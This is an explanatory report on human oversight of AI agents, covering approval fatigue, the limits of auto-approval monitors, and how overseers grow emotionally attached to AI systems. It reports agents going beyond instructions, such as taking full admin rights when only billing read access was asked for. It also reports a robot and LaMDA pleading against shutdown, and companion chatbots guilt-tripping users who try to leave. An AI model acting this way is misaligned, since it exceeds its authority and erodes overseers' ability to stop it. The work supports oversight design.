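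Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

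Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused to approve a dangerous command. In Anthropic's comparison, auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

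Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people. Some testers may have reached their fiftieth prompt because they had been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue probably explains at least part of the decline, since people also pay less attention to security warnings they see repeatedly.

The test has other limits. Nobody's own files were at risk, and an engineer protecting their employer's database might read more carefully. Anthropic was also studying its own product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. A high detection rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' ordinary work.

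In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Willison worries more about outsiders who deliberately hijack an agent than about accidents. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 hijacking attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

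Data from ordinary use also suggest that people pay little attention to permission prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless. People may also reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because the plan is dangerous. Still, the same users do push back when a decision is large enough for them to have an opinion about it.

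Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands.

People who are careful in other parts of their work may still approve actions carelessly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Reviewing the code is no substitute for reviewing the actions, because an action such as deleting data may not show up in the code.

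Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Telling staff about past accidents is therefore probably a weak safeguard.

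Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, it attributes the problem to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A short command that runs a script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

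### What a person adds to an automated check

An employer might hope to get the best protection by using both an automated check and a human reviewer. The counts published by Anthropic allow a rough estimate of how much the human reviewer would add. Simple subtraction gives the numbers that the company did not state directly:

| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
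| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands. People stopped 6 of these, or about 5%. At their usual rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. Adding human review raises the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, and the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The general formula is:

combined detection = c + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of dangerous actions that the automated check catches, and h is the share of its misses that people catch. In this test, the share caught by the check and people together is 0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052 = 0.896.

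h equals people's overall detection rate if the two safeguards fail independently, and is lower if they tend to fail on the same cases. Two smoke alarms that both miss smouldering fires protect a house from those fires no better than one does. Some of the commands in the test may have been hard for both the software and the testers to recognise as harmful.

Shared blind spots are only part of the problem. Even if people had caught 13.6% of the commands auto mode missed, combined detection would have reached only 90.5%. Catching 60% of those commands would have raised it to 95.6%. An employer that wants human review to matter therefore has to make people much better at spotting the cases the software misses.

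The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if they worked alongside the check, but the testers and auto mode judged the commands separately. Someone who knows that software has already cleared a command may look at it less carefully, while someone who sees only three prompts a day may look more carefully. Six is also a small number. If Anthropic used only a few different commands, many of the 116 misses could be the same one or two commands repeated.

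A person can add the most when they have information the software lacks. In an earlier test by Anthropic, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up" proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

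Users know what they meant better than any software does, so it would make sense to ask them about that, with a question such as "Do you want to erase the shared history of this project?" If a prompt only displays the command, users have to make a technical judgement, which people did badly in the larger test.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions and instead step in when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found this pattern in Claude Code use between late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the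 agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users still monitor the agent but no longer approve every step. That may be right, but there is a simpler explanation for part of the increase. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users also chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other beginners at the start.

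People did not always interrupt the agent to prevent harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as not intervening much more often than beginners. The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, from 5% to 9% of turns, but even experienced users leave 91% of turns uninterrupted.

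Interrupting works only if the person is watching and can react before the damage is done. Anyone who turns off routine prompts therefore still needs another protection against fast, irreversible actions, such as a deletion that takes a second.

### Following a robot in a fire

An early experiment suggests that overtrust could also put people in physical danger. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide each participant in an ordinary task, then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants chose to follow the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

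In follow-up studies, some people followed the robot towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, told CBS News that participants followed directions that might have endangered them in a real emergency. People seemed to believe that robots knew more than they really did and never made mistakes.

The participants may have had other reasons for following the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers considered whether participants had realised they were in no real danger, were being polite, or thought the experiment required them to follow. The participants were also members of the public with no duty to supervise the robot, so the result can't show how often a trained technician would do the same.

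Some participants chose not to follow the robot, but only when they saw it make mistakes during the emergency itself. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that an overseer who saw a machine fail last week will distrust it today. A warning is more likely to work if it appears while the overseer is deciding and is about the current fault.

### Fewer and larger decisions

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask people to approve a whole plan or a finished piece of work instead of every command. Users' greater willingness to reject plans supports this, but it does not show that they notice dangerous ones. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate checkpoints to confirming once at the end. That preference is weak evidence that checkpoints catch errors.

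Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying airport lounge access, went beyond what the user had requested.

One group reviewed all 18 actions, seven of which went too far, and blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. For a second group, an automated filter approved eight harmless actions and left people to review the other ten, including the seven that went too far. This group blocked those seven 53.9% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

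A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. For private information, "never" would have blocked every excessive action without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison with the other groups. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor measure of protection.

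These people did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. They may also have wanted some of the actions they approved. Most were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

If people can't be careful with every prompt, an employer has to choose which ones to show them, and prompts for irreversible actions are the obvious choice. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions by agents using its public programming interface appear irreversible. At that rate, a person supervising an employer's own agents would see about 8 requests for every 1,000 actions. The estimate comes from an AI model's classification, and the share will vary between jobs, but it suggests that this kind of review could be manageable.

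Larger decisions also have drawbacks. By the time a person reviews a finished batch, the agent may already have done the damage. If the person approves a plan beforehand instead, the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. The system therefore needs to enforce the plan's limits and ask for approval again before the agent departs from them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when its instructions were ambiguous.

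Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people who refuse a request specify whether they are rejecting a single action or the whole approach. Otherwise, someone who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may soon be asked to let it empty the same folder in some other way. The researchers also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may just have been tired.

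### Recording one's own view first

People often settle for an AI system's answer because they see it before they have formed their own. An approval step can prevent this by requiring the person's answer first. This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick, habitual decisions and makes people think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

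When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately. The three forcing designs reduced this to 48% and raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by seeing bad advice.

Across all the questions, people with forcing designs were about as accurate as those who saw suggestions immediately, and both groups did better than people without AI. The experiment found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, so it gives no reason to prefer having people record an answer over having them wait. The workers were paid a small amount to judge meals, which is quite different from supervising an agent.

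The designs that reduced overreliance most received the worst ratings from users, and they helped some people more than others. On a stricter measure, which required participants to choose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues warn that such designs could widen the gap between these people and everyone else.

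Recording a view before each approval also takes time. An overseer who spends 30 seconds on this 100 times a day loses 50 minutes, and will probably start typing the same thing every time. The method is better suited to a few serious decisions. For instance, before an agent shows which customer accounts it wants to close, the overseer could write down roughly how many they expect. If they expected 20 and the agent lists 2,000, they have a specific reason to stop. Mitchell and colleagues add that someone can examine the recorded answers later.

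### Questions that force reasoning

Designers can also prompt the overseer to explain their decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "What evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments. They also propose making the overseer verify something before a consequential action can go ahead, or choose between alternatives instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation.

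The evidence for these questions comes mostly from research on other kinds of decisions. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which checklists, pauses and similar measures at the time of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. Neither paper tests reasoning questions on people who approve an agent's actions.

People can get used to clicking through a general question. It is safer to ask for a fact that the person can find only by checking, such as the date of the last backup or the name of the database that the agent will change. The system can compare the answer with its own records and refuse to continue if they differ. This check takes more effort to build than a text box, and someone has to keep the questions relevant.

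For the most serious actions, the strongest friction is to make the person carry them out. Auto mode is designed never to approve some data transfers, so the user has to switch it off or run the command personally. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who likewise preferred to carry out justified deletions by hand. That takes longer, but the person at least has to know what they are deleting.

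### Showing uncertainty

An overseer could concentrate on the right cases if the system indicated when it was likely to be wrong. In the meal experiment, though, participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low did no better than those who saw only its suggestion and explanation.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which displaying uncertainty changed how much people relied on AI. But uncertainty is harder to measure reliably in a language model than in older systems that make a single prediction. A model can be wrong and express no doubt, and an overseer who has learned to look for warnings may then check its answer less carefully than if the system never gave warnings.

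Yan measured this problem in software that sorted an agent's tools by what they could do, so that a user's rules would apply to them. When Yan simulated a rule that banned one kind of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11%, but the share of harmless tools that it interrupted or blocked rose from 4% to 7%. The software had made most of its mistakes with high confidence.

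An agent can also stop to ask when it is uncertain. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Its questions can usefully supplement other safeguards, but a lack of questions is not evidence that the work is safe.

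### Explanations

Having the agent explain each request can increase misplaced trust. Buçinca and colleagues describe studies in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent, without checking its content. Mitchell and colleagues add that the explanation may be wrong, or may influence the person before they have formed a view.

Auto mode's design reflects the same concern. The model that judges an agent's actions receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's commentary. Anthropic removed the commentary so that it could not sway the model towards a bad decision. When engineers put the agent's messages and the results of its actions back in, the model became worse at recognising actions that went too far. People may react differently, but the result is a reason to be careful about putting the agent's arguments at the top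 of an approval prompt.

Evidence about the action itself is probably more useful than the agent's reasons for it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. These included reading secret files and running destructive commands. The survey can't show that diffs made developers more careful, because careful developers may be more likely to inspect them.

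An approval prompt could begin with what will change, how much of it, and whether anyone can undo it. The agent's explanation could follow for people who want it. Summarizing the change takes computing time and engineering work, and some effects are hard to predict before a command runs. If the system can't work out what an action will do, the prompt should show a clear warning that the effects are unknown instead of a reassuring description.

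### Whether to automate routine approval

Software companies are already replacing many of these prompts. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is now the default on every plan. In this mode, the agent can read and edit files within a project without approval, and a second AI model checks riskier actions such as shell commands. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the person has to approve actions again.

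The best argument for automating approval is that people who receive hundreds of prompts rarely review them carefully. They click through the prompts or turn them off, so an automated check that misses 11% of dangerous commands may still be a large improvement. Fatigue also doesn't affect an automated check. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to use a role with full administrative control when someone had asked only for permission to read billing data. Auto mode detected the mismatch, which a person on their fiftieth prompt could easily have missed.

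Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm. The comparison supports automation but is much weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigned people to each mode.

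Mitchell and colleagues favor redesigning the work to keep people engaged. They argue that the more an agent does alone, the less its overseer understands and the less prepared they are when it fails. The cases left after an automated check are the ones in which the software gave no warning. Poor results from clicking "approve" are also weak evidence of what people could do with better tools and more time. Participants in Yan's study blocked more than half of the excessive actions when they had to decide on each one separately, in plain language.

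Careless approval could also affect later models. If a developer treats each approval as a sign that the agent did well, training may reward output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. Overseers would then find it even harder to notice mistakes. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not measure it.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is under way. Another objection is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that safety rules require oversight now and that no system is free of failures. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't show that any particular redesign works. Few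 of the proposed measures have been tested with people who supervise agents.

The two sides agree that people should approve some actions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that need no human judgement, and limits on what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The two sides disagree about how much of the routine work a person needs to see to judge the exceptional cases. An experiment could test this by giving one group an automated check alone and another the same check plus a redesigned review of serious actions, then comparing what each group missed over several months.

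Until someone runs that experiment, automating routine approval looks like the better choice for software agents, provided the employer gives people the time and information to review the rest. Suppose an agent maintains a shop's customer database. It could read records and correct spelling in a test copy without asking. An automated check could screen its other commands, and its account could lack permission to export customer data. A person would approve the plan each morning. Before any change to the live database, they would write down how many records they expected it to affect, compare that with the number it would actually affect, and confirm that a recent backup existed. The employer could occasionally plant a known error to find out whether the person still catches it.

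## Recognising and limiting emotional dependence

A good approval step can show an overseer that an agent is about to do damage, but emotional dependence can make the overseer less willing to stop it. An overseer who relies on a system for comfort or company may excuse its errors, confide secrets to it, or hesitate to switch it off. Most of the evidence comes from people who use chatbots privately.

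### How attachment grows out of ordinary work

People can become attached to an AI system without looking for a companion. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues argue that emotional support usually begins as a by-product of a task. For example, a worker asks a chatbot for help with a tense email and complains about the colleague who will receive it. The reply is sympathetic, so the worker says a little more next time.

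Chatbots make emotional dependence easy because they are available at any hour, including straight after an argument or in the middle of a night shift. People also risk less embarrassment by confiding in software than in a colleague. The software usually agrees with them, since companies that measure success by time spent and return visits have a reason to train models that flatter. Many systems also store personal details, so each conversation can pick up where the last one ended.

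A tool for work can have all of these features. A coding agent that accepts every correction with thanks is pleasant to supervise, whether or not it then does the work properly. The memory that lets it follow a project's conventions may also store what its supervisor typed about a divorce. This is also a security risk, because keeping an agent out of its supervisor's mailbox offers little protection against blackmail if the supervisor tells it the same secrets.

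Work tools probably produce weaker attachments than software built for companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. In a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. But these are averages, and an overseer may spend far more time with one system than a typical user does.

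### Hesitating to switch a system off

In the most direct experiment on switching a machine off, from 2018, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues asked people to complete tasks with a small humanoid robot called Nao, then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot had chatted socially with some participants and kept to the task with others. When it was time to switch it off, about half of the 85 participants heard the robot beg them not to and say it was afraid of the dark.

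Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had stayed silent. Some of those who left it on felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. With so few participants, the true share of people who would leave it on could plausibly be between 19% and 45%.

People hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine until it pleaded not to be switched off. Horstmann and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that the sudden emotion clashed with the impression people had formed. Making a system plain and businesslike may therefore not prevent hesitation if it can still make an emotional appeal at shutdown.

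The participants had no duty to switch the robot off, and nothing bad happened if they left it on. A trained overseer with a clear instruction would probably hesitate less, but even a short delay matters if an agent is deleting files.

De Freitas suggests that such reactions come from people's tendency to look after anyone who seems distressed or vulnerable, which is separate from their tendency to seek comfort from those they are attached to. A system that appears to suffer can therefore prompt care from someone who has never sought comfort from it. De Freitas applies this explanation to companion apps and has not tested it on overseers, but it fits the Nao experiment, in which people had known the robot for only a few minutes.

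Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, is the best-known case of a tester forming a bond with a model. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, a conversational language model, for discriminatory or hateful language. Over months of conversation, LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being turned off, and Lemoine concluded that it was sentient. Google examined the claim and rejected it. Lemoine tried to find LaMDA a lawyer and published transcripts of their conversations. In June 2022 Google placed him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. Before losing access, he asked about 200 colleagues to take good care of LaMDA in his absence. Google dismissed him the following month.

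Nobody measured whether Lemoine depended on LaMDA emotionally, and he attributed his conclusion that it was sentient partly to his religious beliefs. But the case shows that a tester's loyalty can shift towards the system being tested. Whether or not such a system could ever be sentient, the employer needs another person who can judge the system and stop it. Lemoine told his employer what he believed, but a tester with the same conviction who quietly softened the test reports would be much harder to notice.

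### Attachment at work

Constance Noonan Hadley and Sarah Wright surveyed 1,545 US knowledge workers who used AI regularly and found that 74% used it for at least one kind of personal or social support, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'*. That figure includes career advice, which 64% had sought. About half used AI for friendship and enjoyment, and 35% used it for emotional support and coping with stress. The last figure is the most relevant to emotional dependence, though it measures only use.

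Of the workers, 52% were still moderately or highly lonely at work, and only 12% said that AI made them feel less lonely. Hadley says the data do not indicate that talking to AI makes people lonelier in general. The concern is more that it replaces contact with other people. Hadley describes no longer contacting colleagues, experts or research assistants for help that AI can now give.

This loss of contact could weaken oversight even if nobody becomes attached. An overseer who used to ask a colleague whether something looked odd may now ask the system that produced it. About 28% of the workers described AI with words such as "teammate" or "friend", and people tend to give a teammate the benefit of the doubt.

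Gkinko and Elbanna's study of a corporate chatbot, summarised in *When AI Gets Personal*, offers better evidence that attachment leads people to excuse errors. Over several years, employees felt empathy and forgiveness towards the chatbot. They were more willing to tolerate its mistakes because they saw it as still learning and felt partly responsible for its development. Such patience may help a company introduce new software, but it is a hazard in an overseer, who may never report an error they have forgiven.

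*When AI Gets Personal* put white-collar employees in a virtual office with three voice-based AI agents that had bodies and distinct personalities. In interviews and observations, employees expressed connection, contentment, amusement and frustration, much as in the earlier study. Some also felt reassured by the relationship, and others felt worthless. A human-like appearance made the agents more engaging, but it also made people more disappointed when an agent failed to behave like a person. The study was exploratory and used a setting that few companies have, so it can't show how common these feelings are.

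### What happens to users over weeks and months

The largest randomised trial comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. People who used it more were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence. The researchers did not control how much people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it for longer. The trial also had no comparison group of people who did not use a chatbot.

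Shi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the trial, report that among trial participants assigned to personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Open-ended conversations had a smaller effect. Non-personal conversations hardly changed either preference, which is somewhat reassuring for overseers, who mostly discuss work. But Fang and colleagues found that among the heaviest users, discussing non-personal topics was associated with greater dependence. Overseers who talk to a system all day are more like those users than like someone who chats for five minutes.

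*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) was a smaller study that followed people for longer. Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 adults a year after they had taken part in a five-week experiment on emotional AI use. The experiment had increased participants' attachment but not their reported dependence, and the researchers found no lasting difference between the groups.

Suh and colleagues then looked for predictors of problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. People who had more reasons for using AI at the start, whether for work, fun, company or escape, had more problematic use a year later. What they used it for explained this link better than how often they used it. Among people who sought company, for example, using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link, and frequency of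 use for 22%. The pattern held even for people who had started with purely practical motives.

That supports the idea that task use can drift into emotional use, but the order of events is uncertain because the researchers measured emotional use and problematic use at the same time. The two questionnaires also overlap, since turning to AI to relieve anxiety counts as a sign of problematic use. Most people had few problems, and only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint of the scale. Those who dropped out before the follow-up were more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition, so the study may have missed some of the worst cases.

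In another trial, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The word games were more habit-forming. The companion had no significant effect on people's social lives overall, although those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect. Three weeks of assigned use may be too short for an attachment to form, and a habit is not the same as a need for comfort. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that anyone who talks to a chatbot every day is becoming dependent.

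OpenAI also estimates a low rate, with about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showing heightened emotional attachment to it, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. At that rate, a company with 20 overseers would expect none. The rate might be higher among people who work with a system all day, but nobody has measured it.

Incident records contain the most serious cases of dependence. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two public databases and found 54 that involved unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency. In 49 of them, the user took part in each step, usually by talking to a chatbot. In one case, a 14-year-old boy became intensely attached to a Character.AI companion and died by suicide. Journalists or campaigners noticed these cases, so their share of the total doesn't show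 how common dependence is. An overseer who gradually stopped reporting an agent's errors would be unlikely to appear in such a database.

The fatal Autopilot crash of 2016 is the case closest to oversight. The driver had praised the system in videos and used it regularly for months. On his last trip, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes, despite 13 warnings. This looks more like complacency than a need for comfort, but Wang and colleagues count both kinds of dependency together. Apart from Lemoine and this driver, almost none of the evidence concerns people responsible for supervising the system.

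### Companion chatbots that discourage people from leaving

Some companion apps exploit users' attachment. De Freitas describes an audit of five major apps, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation. Some replies made the user feel guilty for neglecting the companion. Others implied that the user needed the companion's permission to leave, including one that described the companion grabbing the user's wrist. In an experiment with members of the public, these tactics kept people in the conversation longer.

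De Freitas argues that such messages make leaving harder because the user gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need them. The companies profit from longer conversations, so they have a motive to use these messages that the seller of a factory robot or a coding agent may not have. But a language model can produce a similar appeal without anyone designing it to, as LaMDA did. An employer can check for this before deployment by starting a shutdown at several points in a task and reading what the system writes.

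### Spotting dependence in an overseer

People can feel warmly towards an AI system without being harmed. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, reserve the term emotional overreliance for use that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces a person's independence. They examined 114 conversations that adults donated from Character.AI and Replika. At least one relevant behaviour appeared in 63.2% of them, but signs of harm in only 10.5%. Harm depended on how the behaviours combined, for instance whether a distressed person also deferred to the chatbot's judgement and had little other support.

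A manager should look for a pattern of warning signs. Suh and colleagues list signs such as losing sleep, hiding one's use from others and turning to the system to relieve anxiety, which researchers have borrowed from studies of other compulsive technology use. These signs matter more when the person's oversight also changes. For example, an overseer might defend the system against reasonable criticism, put off reporting its faults, or object strongly to replacing it.

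Nguyen and colleagues found language models that could satisfactorily identify 12 of 14 relevant behaviours in transcripts. But an employer that scanned its staff's private conversations would give them a reason to hide any dependence. Asking a colleague to review a sample of the output the overseer has already checked would be less intrusive. If the colleague finds many more faults than the overseer reported, the cause could be dependence, but it could equally be complacency or tiredness. The employer then needs to ask the overseer about it without treating attachment as misconduct.

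### Testing models for emotional reliance

Developers can also test whether a model encourages dependence. OpenAI introduced such a test in October 2025 and reported the first results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company collects difficult conversations, and an AI grader checks whether the model's replies break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The August version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time, and the version updated in October passed 97.6% of the time.

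Later results have been less consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that in November both models did slightly worse than their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives figures for voice models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives figures for an August update to ChatGPT.

| Model | What the test used | Previous model's score | New model's score |
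|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (October 2025) | Difficult conversations | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 (July 2026) | Recordings from real users | 88% | 82% |
| GPT-Live-1 (July 2026) | Invented voice prompts | 72% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Long simulated conversations | 98.9% | 96.1% |

Readers can compare scores within a row but not across rows, because the tests differ. OpenAI says the fall on real voice recordings was not statistically significant, and it found no significant fall for GPT-5.6 Sol either. But the voice results suggest that a model can improve on invented examples without improving on real conversations, which are messier.

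The test cases are deliberately hard, so a score of 96.1% does not mean that 4% of ordinary replies encourage dependence. The August figures apply to ChatGPT's new default models, so they leave out people who supervised OpenAI's coding agent Codex or used its ChatGPT Work product, both of which still ran earlier versions of GPT-5.6 at the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It reports improved results on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists newer cards, including an October update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so an employer should check the card for the exact model its staff use.

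Even a perfect score would not show that people stay independent, because the tests assess what the model writes, while dependence develops in a person over weeks. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a series of replies can do harm even if each one is acceptable. OpenAI's long simulated conversations begin to address this, but they don't reproduce a person's daily use over a year.

### Changing the system and the job

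An employer can start by making the system less like a person. De Freitas recommends removing features that exploit people's urge to give care, such as simulated distress and appeals to guilt when a user leaves. The employer could also remove a supervised agent's human name and face, and instruct it not to describe feelings about its work or being stopped. On shutdown, the agent should report only what the overseer needs to know, such as which task is unfinished and whether any files are in an unsafe state.

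People may find a plain system less pleasant to use, and a natural conversation can help an overseer find out quickly what an agent has done. The employer can keep the clear language, leave out the personality, and limit the agent's memory to the project. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit how much a system remembers from one emotionally supportive conversation to the next, because memory speeds up attachment, though they cite no trial of such a limit.

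People can also suffer when a company changes a system they are attached to. When Replika removed a feature for erotic role-play, its users' posts on Reddit became sadder and contained more signs of poor mental health, according to De Freitas. ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 caused a similar but milder reaction. Employers should therefore tell staff in advance when they will replace a model, what will change and how long the old one will remain available. Staff also need this notice because the new model may be more or less reliable than the old one, so they may have to adjust how much they trust it. In an emergency, however, no notice period should delay switching off a dangerous system.

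Rotating overseers between systems would limit how long any one person works with the same agent. It would also bring in someone who has no history with the agent and may be less inclined to excuse its habits. But a newcomer doesn't know which of those habits are dangerous. One compromise would be to keep a regular overseer for each system and have a second person, with full authority to stop the system, review it every few weeks. None of the studies above tested whether rotation protects against attachment, so this advice is based only on reasoning.

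Somewhat more evidence supports human contact at work. Hadley and Wright found that highly lonely employees had 27% lower job satisfaction and a 90% greater intention to quit, although the survey can't show whether the loneliness came first. Hadley suggests spending some of the time AI saves on shared meals and other activities, and setting up AI tools so they sometimes send people to a colleague instead of answering. Canadian HR Reporter adds that coaching, mentoring and handling conflicts should remain mainly human work. Only 33% of the workers had received any guidance from their leaders on how AI might affect relationships at work.

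The simplest safeguard for overseers is a short daily conversation with another overseer about what their systems got wrong. This gives them company and makes it normal to criticise the systems.

### China's rules on human-like AI

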